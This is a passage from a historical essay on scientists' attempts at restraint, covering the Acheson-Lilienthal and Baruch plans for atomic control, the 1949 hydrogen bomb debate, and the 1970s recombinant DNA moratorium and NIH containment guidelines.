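These are compatible with his earlier remarks about necessity if he meant that scientists cannot help finding things out. He warned that bombs would be cheap and that any strong nation could make them, but he also said they would be universal only "if people wish to make them universal". Governments could still choose not to manufacture them.

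The remark about necessity is poor evidence of why anyone built the bomb. Oppenheimer made it three months after Hiroshima, to people who had good reason to welcome it, and it doesn't account for Rotblat, who did stop working on the bomb. Oppenheimer's proposals are better evidence of what he believed at the time, because he was already advising the government and soon had a chance to act on them.

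### The Atomic Development Authority

After Hiroshima, scientists at the project's sites formed associations that eventually merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for international control. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited from December 1945, published much of the debate. The government was receptive, and in January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The consultants took their main idea from Oppenheimer, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and had finished their plan by 17 March.

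The consultants started from the problem that a country could use the same uranium and much of the same equipment for power stations or for bombs. If governments merely promised to use them peacefully, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out where the ore was going. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should do all the dangerous work itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, mine and refine the ore, and run the plants that could produce bomb material. Anybody else who opened a uranium mine or built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with it, so an inspector would only have to find the mine.

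Countries could still do safer work under licence. The authority would lease them fuel for research reactors and later for power stations, after approving the designs. It would first "denature" the fuel by mixing in isotopes (variants of the same element) that made it hard to use in a bomb. The authority's engineers would visit to give technical help, and would also see what was going on. The authority would do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would understand the danger if anyone discovered a new route to a bomb. It would spread its plants across countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

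A government could still seize the plants, so the plan would warn other countries more than it would prevent a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the United Nations, estimated that a country could make a bomb within a year of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Denaturing was also less of an obstacle than newspaper readers had come to think, and the State Department (1946) issued a statement in April to correct them.

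The plan was a clear case of redirection, since its designers assumed that knowledge would spread and tried to control uranium instead. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales (2026) quotes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that without uranium, no amount of knowledge could make a bomb. The plan also required the United States to give up secrets and eventually its monopoly. Its main technical assumption was that uranium was scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found that it was much more common than people had believed.

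### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

On the day Acheson's committee delivered the plan, Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents, as his negotiator. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties, a subject the consultants had deliberately avoided because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

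Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then discuss how to enforce the ban. He refused to give up the veto. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. On 31 December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

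Baruch's penalties made the plan easier to refuse, but a milder version would probably have failed too. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. That November, Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent inspection, after one of his scientific advisers complained that the Soviet side seemed to oppose verification altogether. But Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", given how far apart the two powers were. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also faulted his own government for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

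Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Stalin and Truman were probably right about each other, which made it harder for either to stop. This is why Bohr had wanted talks to begin before any bombs existed.

### What the scientists gave up, and when

For most of the scientists, supporting control involved little time or risk. Franck's committee did its work in about a week. Answering Daniels's poll took a few minutes, and nobody had to sign. Signing Szilard's petition was riskier. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found postwar lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists do not show that any particular signer lost a job for signing.

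A few scientists bore a greater burden. *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, an article on the Antiwar.com blog, describes how the FBI followed Szilard while Groves asked Churchill's scientific adviser how to combat him. Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin* for the rest of his life. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. A box containing all his research notes then disappeared on the train to New York. He switched from his line of research to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss nuclear dangers.

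Most of the scientists' effort to secure international control came late. Bohr wrote his memorandum a year before the first test, when the project was already well advanced. The Franck Report came five weeks before the test and ten days after the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb. While the scientists still feared a German bomb, they had a good reason to wait, since nobody was going to negotiate controls with Hitler. That reason was gone by the end of 1944, but almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working on the bomb.

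Chicago was different partly because its scientists had finished their main tasks and had time to talk, while those at Los Alamos were rushing to finish the weapon. Beliefs about the Soviet Union explain the timing less well. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science since 1940, so the Chicago scientists could have made most of their case against relying on secrecy years earlier.

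## The hydrogen bomb: advisers divided over whether it had to be built

The advisers who disagreed about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had read much the same secret reports, so differences in information explain little of their disagreement. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make heavy forms of hydrogen fuse, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel, which is cheap. American physicists had studied the idea since 1942 and called it the Super, but did little work on it after the war. Then, in September 1949, an American plane picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, and some scientists called for an all-out effort to build the Super.

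Few of the advisers held one view throughout. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton jointly advised against the hydrogen bomb in September 1945. Compton explained that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. Oppenheimer and Fermi went along with slow research on the bomb from 1947, after the Baruch plan failed, but opposed the bomb again in October 1949. By early 1950 Lawrence and Compton were campaigning for it.

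### The report of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of them would endorse the programme. They all hoped that nobody would develop the weapon and were reluctant to see the United States develop it first.

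The advisers who opposed building the hydrogen bomb gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. They still supported other nuclear weapons. Their report called for more bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and it supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that gets extra power from a little fusion fuel.

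Six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote in a separate annex that the bomb "should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own. If the Soviets used one, they wrote, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs. They also saw a chance for the United States to set an example by holding back, and so limit "the totality of war".

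Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it, and others could probably detect the test from outside. Fermi later summed up his view in testimony: "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

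Fermi and Rabi, unlike the majority, therefore made American restraint depend on what the Soviet Union did. Yet they agreed with the majority that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. As Galison and Bernstein point out, they never explained why the United States would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets built one.

Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, tried to estimate the weapon's value that December. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. One Super would take the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. Allowing for the other resources required, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources. If he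 was right, the United States could have tolerated a Soviet monopoly on the Super for a while.

In 1954, when the government was deciding whether he was a security risk, Oppenheimer described the majority's position in less absolute terms. He testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The government's lawyer then read him the word "never", and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints the exchange.

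### "Only a matter of time"

The bomb's advocates thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb was "only a matter of time", according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later a critic of the decision to build the weapon. Teller had gone further in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. He added that countries would be better able to agree on international control if they knew the full extent of the danger. By October 1949 he was arguing mainly about the Soviet Union, and said the American position would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first.

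Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told a senator that the Soviets might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviet Union could not easily match American production of atomic bombs and so had every incentive to go straight to the Super. They also pointed out that it had Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading expert on the light elements. But Kapitsa had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 and lost his institute the following year.

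Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, told Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He put three written questions to Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners. Smyth answered "yes" to the first two, whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb and whether they might try. The third was whether the United States could then afford not to have one. Smyth answered "I don't know" and asked in return whether it could afford the international situation it had helped to create. Strauss thought the third answer followed from the first two, but Smyth still opposed the bomb.

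Smyth and the committee's majority differed from Strauss mainly over how much a Soviet bomb would matter. Oppenheimer may have made a stronger claim in private. Alvarez testified that Oppenheimer told him over lunch, during the October meeting, that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, and otherwise would not. The annex Oppenheimer signed the next day does not depend on that prediction. Alvarez was testifying against him, from memory, more than four years later, so the annex is better evidence of what Oppenheimer was willing to defend.

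### Truman's decision

In November the commissioners split three to two against the bomb. They told Truman in a report, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the commission could not settle the matter alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 Acheson and two other officials recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting.

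Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side made much difference, because Truman and Acheson were already inclined towards the bomb. The public was more willing to try for an agreement. In a poll that March, 68% wanted the government to seek international control before going ahead, although more than 60% expected the attempt to fail. The government did not try. McGeorge Bundy, later a national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither the American nor the Soviet government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

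### A "technically sweet" design

Truman had approved a weapon that nobody knew how to build. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was "no clear technical program" in January 1950 and that adding people would not have sped up the work over the next year. New calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. Then, early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different way to use the energy of the atomic explosion, and the bomb looked practical and fairly cheap. By Teller's own account, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach at a meeting in Princeton that June.

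In 1954, Oppenheimer explained this change of mind by saying that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about its use afterwards. In another passage in Polenberg's edition, he called the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" and the 1949 version a tortured thing. While the design was bad, he said, people could also argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. He could not imagine the committee writing its 1949 report in the same tone if its members had known what they knew by 1951.

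This admission is damaging because the majority had written that the bomb should "never" be produced while giving it a better than even chance of working, so their moral argument should have held even after a good design was found. But Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the programme, and it helped him to present his opposition as partly technical. The design's elegance was also not the only reason to change sides. If American physicists could find a workable design, Soviet physicists probably could too, and this mattered most to Bethe.

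Oppenheimer still sought restraint after the new design appeared. In the spring of 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list him as a member, along with Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Bundy was the panel's secretary. The panel proposed postponing the first thermonuclear test, due that autumn, and seeking a Soviet-American ban on all such tests. Like Fermi and Rabi, it reasoned that a country could not develop the bomb without a test. Both sides could have continued their calculations while they negotiated.

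According to Galison and Bernstein, the panel found no support in Washington. Truman wanted to postpone the test until after the November election to keep it out of the campaign, but his atomic energy advisers said that even a short delay would be too wasteful. The United States exploded the device on 1 November 1952, three days before the vote.

### Which came first, the belief or the design?

More than five years before he had a working design, Teller believed that nobody could prevent the bomb. That belief may have helped produce the design. In a 1952 memorandum, Bethe wrote that the calculations of Ulam and Fermi would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's persistence led to the new idea. Bethe called the discovery a matter of inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Teller thought it followed naturally from earlier work and might have come years sooner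 if Los Alamos had tried harder.

Each account suited its author, since Bethe was defending Los Alamos, and later Oppenheimer, against the charge of delay, and Teller was among those making the charge. Soviet physicists worked out a similar design in 1954, which suggests that somebody else would have found it within a few years. But they already knew the Americans had exploded something enormous, which must have encouraged them to keep looking.

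Oppenheimer's belief also came before the design, but he acted against that belief. On 21 October 1949 he wrote to Conant that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work", but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. He added, "We have always known it had to be done". Nine days later he signed the majority annex. He later gave much of the credit to Conant, who had refused to accept the weapon. Conant's refusal apparently influenced Oppenheimer more that weekend than his own belief that the work was inevitable.

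Bethe, by contrast, opposed the bomb before he worked on it. When Teller tried to recruit him in October 1949, he seriously considered going, but refused after a long talk with Victor Weisskopf about what would be left of the world after a war with such bombs. In February 1950 he joined eleven other physicists in calling for a pledge that the United States would never use the bomb first. He also told the director of Los Alamos that he would take no part in discussions of the Super but might reconsider if war broke out. After the Korean War began that June, he reluctantly agreed to advise the project, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. Once the 1951 design convinced him that it was possible, he joined the work in earnest because he thought the United States was now in a race it had to win.

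He had stated his conditions in advance, so it is hard to dismiss his later reasons as excuses. Ulam's case is less clear. He gave the replacement excuse in his 1976 memoirs, a quarter of a century after the work. In a passage that Galison and Bernstein quote, he called it conceited for scientists to think that nobody else could do the work if they refused.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

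Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet thermonuclear project in 1948 and became one of its leading designers. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin or Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, from building the bomb. He thought they would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness and built the bomb anyway. By then Sakharov had spent two decades as a dissident and had no reason to favor Teller's side of the argument.

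His testimony is strong evidence that Truman's decision did not start the Soviet programme, since Sakharov's group was already at work a year and a half earlier. It also counts heavily against the hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. But American work had influenced the Soviet programme. In his 1996 history of the programme, the Russian physicist German Goncharov found that the government stepped up the work in 1948 after the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on material about the Super. The design Fuchs described would not have worked, so he probably alarmed the Soviets more than he helped them.

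Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's diplomacy, and he was guessing how Stalin would have responded to an offer that nobody made. A test ban would also have differed from a renunciation, because each side could have watched for the other's explosions. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test, and his successors might have answered differently, though they continued the programme they inherited.

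But Fermi and Rabi's plan did not require Stalin to be trustworthy, because the United States could have waited and watched. The risk was how much it would lose if the Soviets went ahead. York worked this out for what he considered the worst plausible case, in which the United States started only after the Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its power from fusion, and then took as long as it actually took after January 1950. It would have exploded its first hydrogen device in April 1956, about five months after the Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb. In the meantime it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it had tested one about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

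York's estimate suggests that waiting would have been fairly safe, but he made it with hindsight. In 1950 nobody in Washington knew how fast the Soviet programme would progress. If Bethe was right that Teller and Ulam's idea was an unpredictable inspiration, a later American programme might also have taken much longer than York allowed.

### Bethe, Teller and the test ban

Bethe later did the kind of monitoring that Fermi and Rabi had been counting on. He headed a committee that analysed Soviet tests using fallout samples and seismographic recordings, as Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* describes. In 1958 he chaired a government panel on whether the United States could verify a ban on testing, and that summer he helped represent the country at a conference of experts in Geneva. The following year Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion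 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Bethe wanted a ban and disliked this conclusion, but he checked the theory, found it correct and presented it to the Soviet delegates himself.

Teller opposed a ban on nuclear tests throughout. The National Security Archive describes Eisenhower as personally interested in halting tests, while Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, fervently supported them. In June 1957 Teller and Lawrence went to the White House to argue that more testing would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. Eisenhower suggested sharing the technology with the Soviets. Teller asked an aide outside the Oval Office to tell the President that sharing it would not be a good idea, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. In 1963 Teller testified in the Senate against the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space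 and under water.

Teller supported some safeguards. From the late 1940s he chaired the commission's first committee on reactor safety, which annoyed reactor builders with its caution, and he later campaigned for fallout shelters and missile defence. He favoured containment and defence, and distrusted any measure that required the United States to hold back. This fits the redirection prediction. But Bethe worked on the bomb because he thought the Soviets would otherwise get it first, and then spent years trying to make restraint verifiable.

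Opposing the hydrogen bomb could damage a scientist's standing. Conant lost an election for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950, and a Berkeley chemist who supported the bomb later told the FBI that he had helped defeat Conant. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition. All eight hostile witnesses at his hearing had supported the weapon in 1949. Teller was one of them, and many physicists never forgave him for his testimony.

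## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium and laboratory containment

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment, and by all accounts everyone did. Leo Szilard had tried something similar with fission research in 1939 and failed. The biologists' halt lasted about seven months, until they replaced it with rules for containing the work. They began to relax those rules in earnest at the end of 1978, when most of them thought the danger was small.

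### The technique and the feared hazards

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, described the method in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Researchers extract DNA from two kinds of cell and cut it with enzymes that leave matching ends, so pieces from either source can join. One piece is the vector, a carrier that can copy itself inside a host cell. It is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. They put the combined molecule into a host, most often the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides.

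The first recombinant DNA molecules took months of skilled work. But in 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford joined two plasmids with a single enzyme and grew them in *E. coli*. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Unlike building a hydrogen bomb, which needed a government's money, this work could be done in an ordinary university laboratory.

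*E. coli* was a worrying choice of host because it lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that an escaped strain might spread antibiotic resistance, make a toxin or carry cancer-causing genes from a tumour virus. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, lists eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973. One came from "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up an organism's entire DNA and cloned the fragments without knowing what was in them. Many people in the field had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that they sucked cultures into glass pipettes with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

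There was also a good argument that most escaped bacteria would die out, because foreign genes are usually a burden. NIH gave an example in which modified bacteria start as 90% of a population but grow 10% more slowly than ordinary bacteria. They fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days if a generation lasts an hour. But a gene for antibiotic resistance would help the bacteria wherever people were using the antibiotic.

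### Berg gives up an experiment

In 1971 Berg's group planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's genes would reproduce in *E. coli*, and she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone that part of the work. His group made the hybrid DNA in 1972 without putting it into bacteria.

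Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists who wrote to ask for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he said. His abstention had achieved little, since other people could do the work and meant to. He could have taken this as a reason to go back to the experiment, but he tried to get everyone to stop.

The virologist Andrew Lewis of NIH had already found it hard to impose caution on his own. He had made hybrids of SV40 and a human respiratory virus, and would not share them unless recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were several ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples a month later. NIH then required recipients to sign an agreement, but according to Fredrickson some did not keep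 to it.

In June 1973 Boyer described his and Cohen's results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, urged the chairs to discuss the hazards. The next morning those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee and agreed to publish their request. The academy asked Berg to lead it.

### The letter of July 1974

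Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a geneticist, said that if they had any guts "we'd tell people not to do these experiments". Their letter appeared in *Science* that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), with Watson, Boyer and Cohen among the signatories. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

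- giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, or combining resistances that did not already occur together in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The signatories also wanted scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, and they called for NIH guidelines and an international meeting to consider what to do next. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They did not write that the research was bound to go ahead. They asked for a halt until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

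Some affected scientists gave up work they had planned or begun. David Baltimore, a signatory, set aside studies of polio virus. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments of the first type and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing that the restrictions should be tighter in places. But stopping together put scientists at much less of a disadvantage than stopping alone would have, because their rivals were waiting too.

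### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

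The scientists disagreed about how much protection they needed. A panel on plasmids presented a long scheme that graded experiments by hazard. The virus panel thought that existing rules for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. Lewis, the virus panel's only dissenter, asked scientists to wait until safer vectors existed. The next day the panel changed its position and recommended both secure laboratories and weakened organisms. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, had been promoting the use of weakened organisms, which he called biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory.

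On the last morning, a large majority supported Brenner's proposal that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' full statement. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. NIH's advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules.

### Matching containment to risk

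NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They rated containment on two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. The organism scale applied to K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. The definitions below come from NIH and from the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

| Level | Requirement |
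|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary microbiological practice on open benches |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that throws a lot of droplets into the air |
| P3 | A separate area with inward airflow, and safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A sealed, isolated facility with airlocks, exit showers and treated exhaust air |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that on average only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
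| EK3 | An EK2 organism whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Researchers placed an experiment on these scales by considering where the foreign DNA came from, how well they had purified it, and how easily the vector and host could survive or spread. DNA from animals closely related to humans ranked as more dangerous, partly because it was more likely to contain viruses that infect people. A laboratory could often trade one kind of containment for the other. For example, shotgun experiments with primate DNA needed either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host.

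The guidelines banned some experiments, including those using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens. Scientists also needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of a culture that they knew made a harmful product. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar rules, and some work with SV40 DNA that Asilomar would have allowed with minimal containment now needed P3 or P4. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee. NIH could cut off funding for breaking the rules, but it had no such power over privately funded research.

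Nobody had yet made a dangerous organism this way, so all these rankings were guesses, as NIH admitted. But laboratories had already used the same kinds of barrier to contain known pathogens.

### Curtiss's weakened bacterium

EK2 required a bacterium that did not exist when the scientists met at Asilomar. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that Curtiss proposed a mutant strain that would self-destruct if it escaped, and volunteered to engineer it himself. The result was χ1776, a version of K-12 with several crippling mutations. According to the patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, some of these mutations made the cells fragile, which also helped researchers extract the recombinant DNA. Another left the bacterium vulnerable to bile in the gut.

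χ1776 needed more than one weakening mutation. Its weakness to bile disappeared by chance in between one cell in 10 million and one in a billion, and a millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion cells. But if two such weaknesses each disappear independently in one cell in 10 million, only one cell in 100 trillion will lose both. When other researchers tried to establish χ1776 in rats and mice with no competing gut bacteria, they could not recover any living cells of the strain.

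A strain that barely met the EK2 standard would still have left about ten survivors from a spilled millilitre and 10,000 from a litre, so sealed laboratories remained useful. Such a strain also allowed more experiments, so even scientists who cared little about the hazard had a reason to want one. Curtiss had taken the hazard seriously enough to stop his own work before he offered to build χ1776. According to the National Library of Medicine, he later came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for looser rules.

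### What people thought nobody could stop

NIH made the clearest claim that the research would continue. In 1976 it considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA work, but concluded that this "would not necessarily result in the cessation of such research", because other funders in the United States and abroad could support it. A funding ban might reduce the risk without eliminating it. NIH also expected a ban to delay the work significantly, so its claim was modest. Its other arguments for guidelines included the medical benefits of the research and America's scientific standing.

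Part of the worry about foreign laboratories was who would set the rules. NIH argued that other countries were using its guidelines as a model and that the United States would lose this influence if it banned the work. In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, a study of some 32 states, Russell (1984) found that other countries often borrowed and adapted American and British safeguards. Scientists who moved abroad would therefore not necessarily have escaped regulation.

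At Asilomar, people talked more about legislation than about research being unstoppable. Lederberg warned that the plasmid panel's recommendations might become law. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say and that they could be personally liable for accidents. One suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their work. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. Because they expected outside regulation, they were more willing to accept strict rules of their own.

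The lawyers' forecast was largely right. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, including one that carried fines of up to $50,000 and possible imprisonment. None became law, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance with standards slightly stricter than NIH's. Newspaper reports of Asilomar had helped alarm the public, so the scientists' caution probably encouraged some of the legislation they hoped to prevent.

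### Watson changes his mind

Many opponents of the controls argued simply that the work was safe. Watson is the best-known example, although he had once been cautious. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. Watson disagreed, and said the National Cancer Institute must either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. He signed the letter in 1974. At Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium without the plasmid panel's categorical restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

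Distillations quotes Watson as later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Scientists had shown they could stop the research, but he thought they had no good reason to. Cohen and Boyer also criticised the process. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

The belief that the work was safe suited people who wanted to continue it, as does the belief that somebody else would do it anyway. But scientists could test whether the work was safe. Anderson had done experiments on the question, whereas Watson could point to little new evidence by February 1975.

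### Sinsheimer and Chargaff

Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, was one of the few prominent biologists who wanted deeper limits. Nobody knew how often bacteria exchanged genes with animals and plants in nature. Sinsheimer worried that they seldom did, and that scientists were about to break down a barrier whose purpose they did not understand. In a letter about the guidelines, he accepted that there might be no hazard but wrote that any hazard would be "uniquely irreversible". He wanted NIH to rewrite the guidelines with this in mind.

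Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements helped reveal how DNA's bases pair, warned in a 1976 letter to *Science* that "you cannot recall a new form of life." He wanted to prohibit the use of bacteria that live in people and eventually to confine all recombinant DNA research to one place. He also asked what right scientists had to interfere with evolution to satisfy their curiosity.

Their argument exposes a weakness in containment. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 laboratories each have a one in 10,000 chance of letting a dangerous organism escape in any year. The chance of at least one escape within ten years is 63%. If the organism can establish itself outside, better laboratories mostly postpone the harm. The disagreement with NIH was therefore about whether a modified bacterium could survive and spread outside the laboratory. That is also why biological containment answered part of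 the objection.

Later evidence weakened the biological part of their argument. K-12 proved very poor at surviving in people, and biologists learned that DNA often moves between organisms in nature. That evidence was irrelevant to Chargaff's question of whether scientists had the right to do such things at all. Neither man treated the research as unstoppable, and both wanted more restraint than their colleagues did. But they also thought the possible harm was worse, which is enough to explain why they wanted more restraint.

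### Compliance and its costs

The National Library of Medicine and Grace both say that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Compliance was easier because the halt was short and covered only certain experiments, and because most of the field depended on NIH for money. NIH expected voluntary compliance with the Asilomar rules to erode over time, which was one reason it added penalties.

The guidelines slowed research for longer than the moratorium had. Scientists had to persuade their universities to pay for secure laboratories, and some experiments had to wait until NIH certified a suitable host. In Cambridge, Harvard and MIT halted P3 work for several months while a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, studied the question. By 1977, hearings and letters left Berg hardly any time for research. He wrote to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

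The best-known breach came during the race to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH's committee had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They learned of the mistake on 1 March. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, had used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. The insulin team announced its success in May, and the violation became public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team doing similar experiments was taking much longer.

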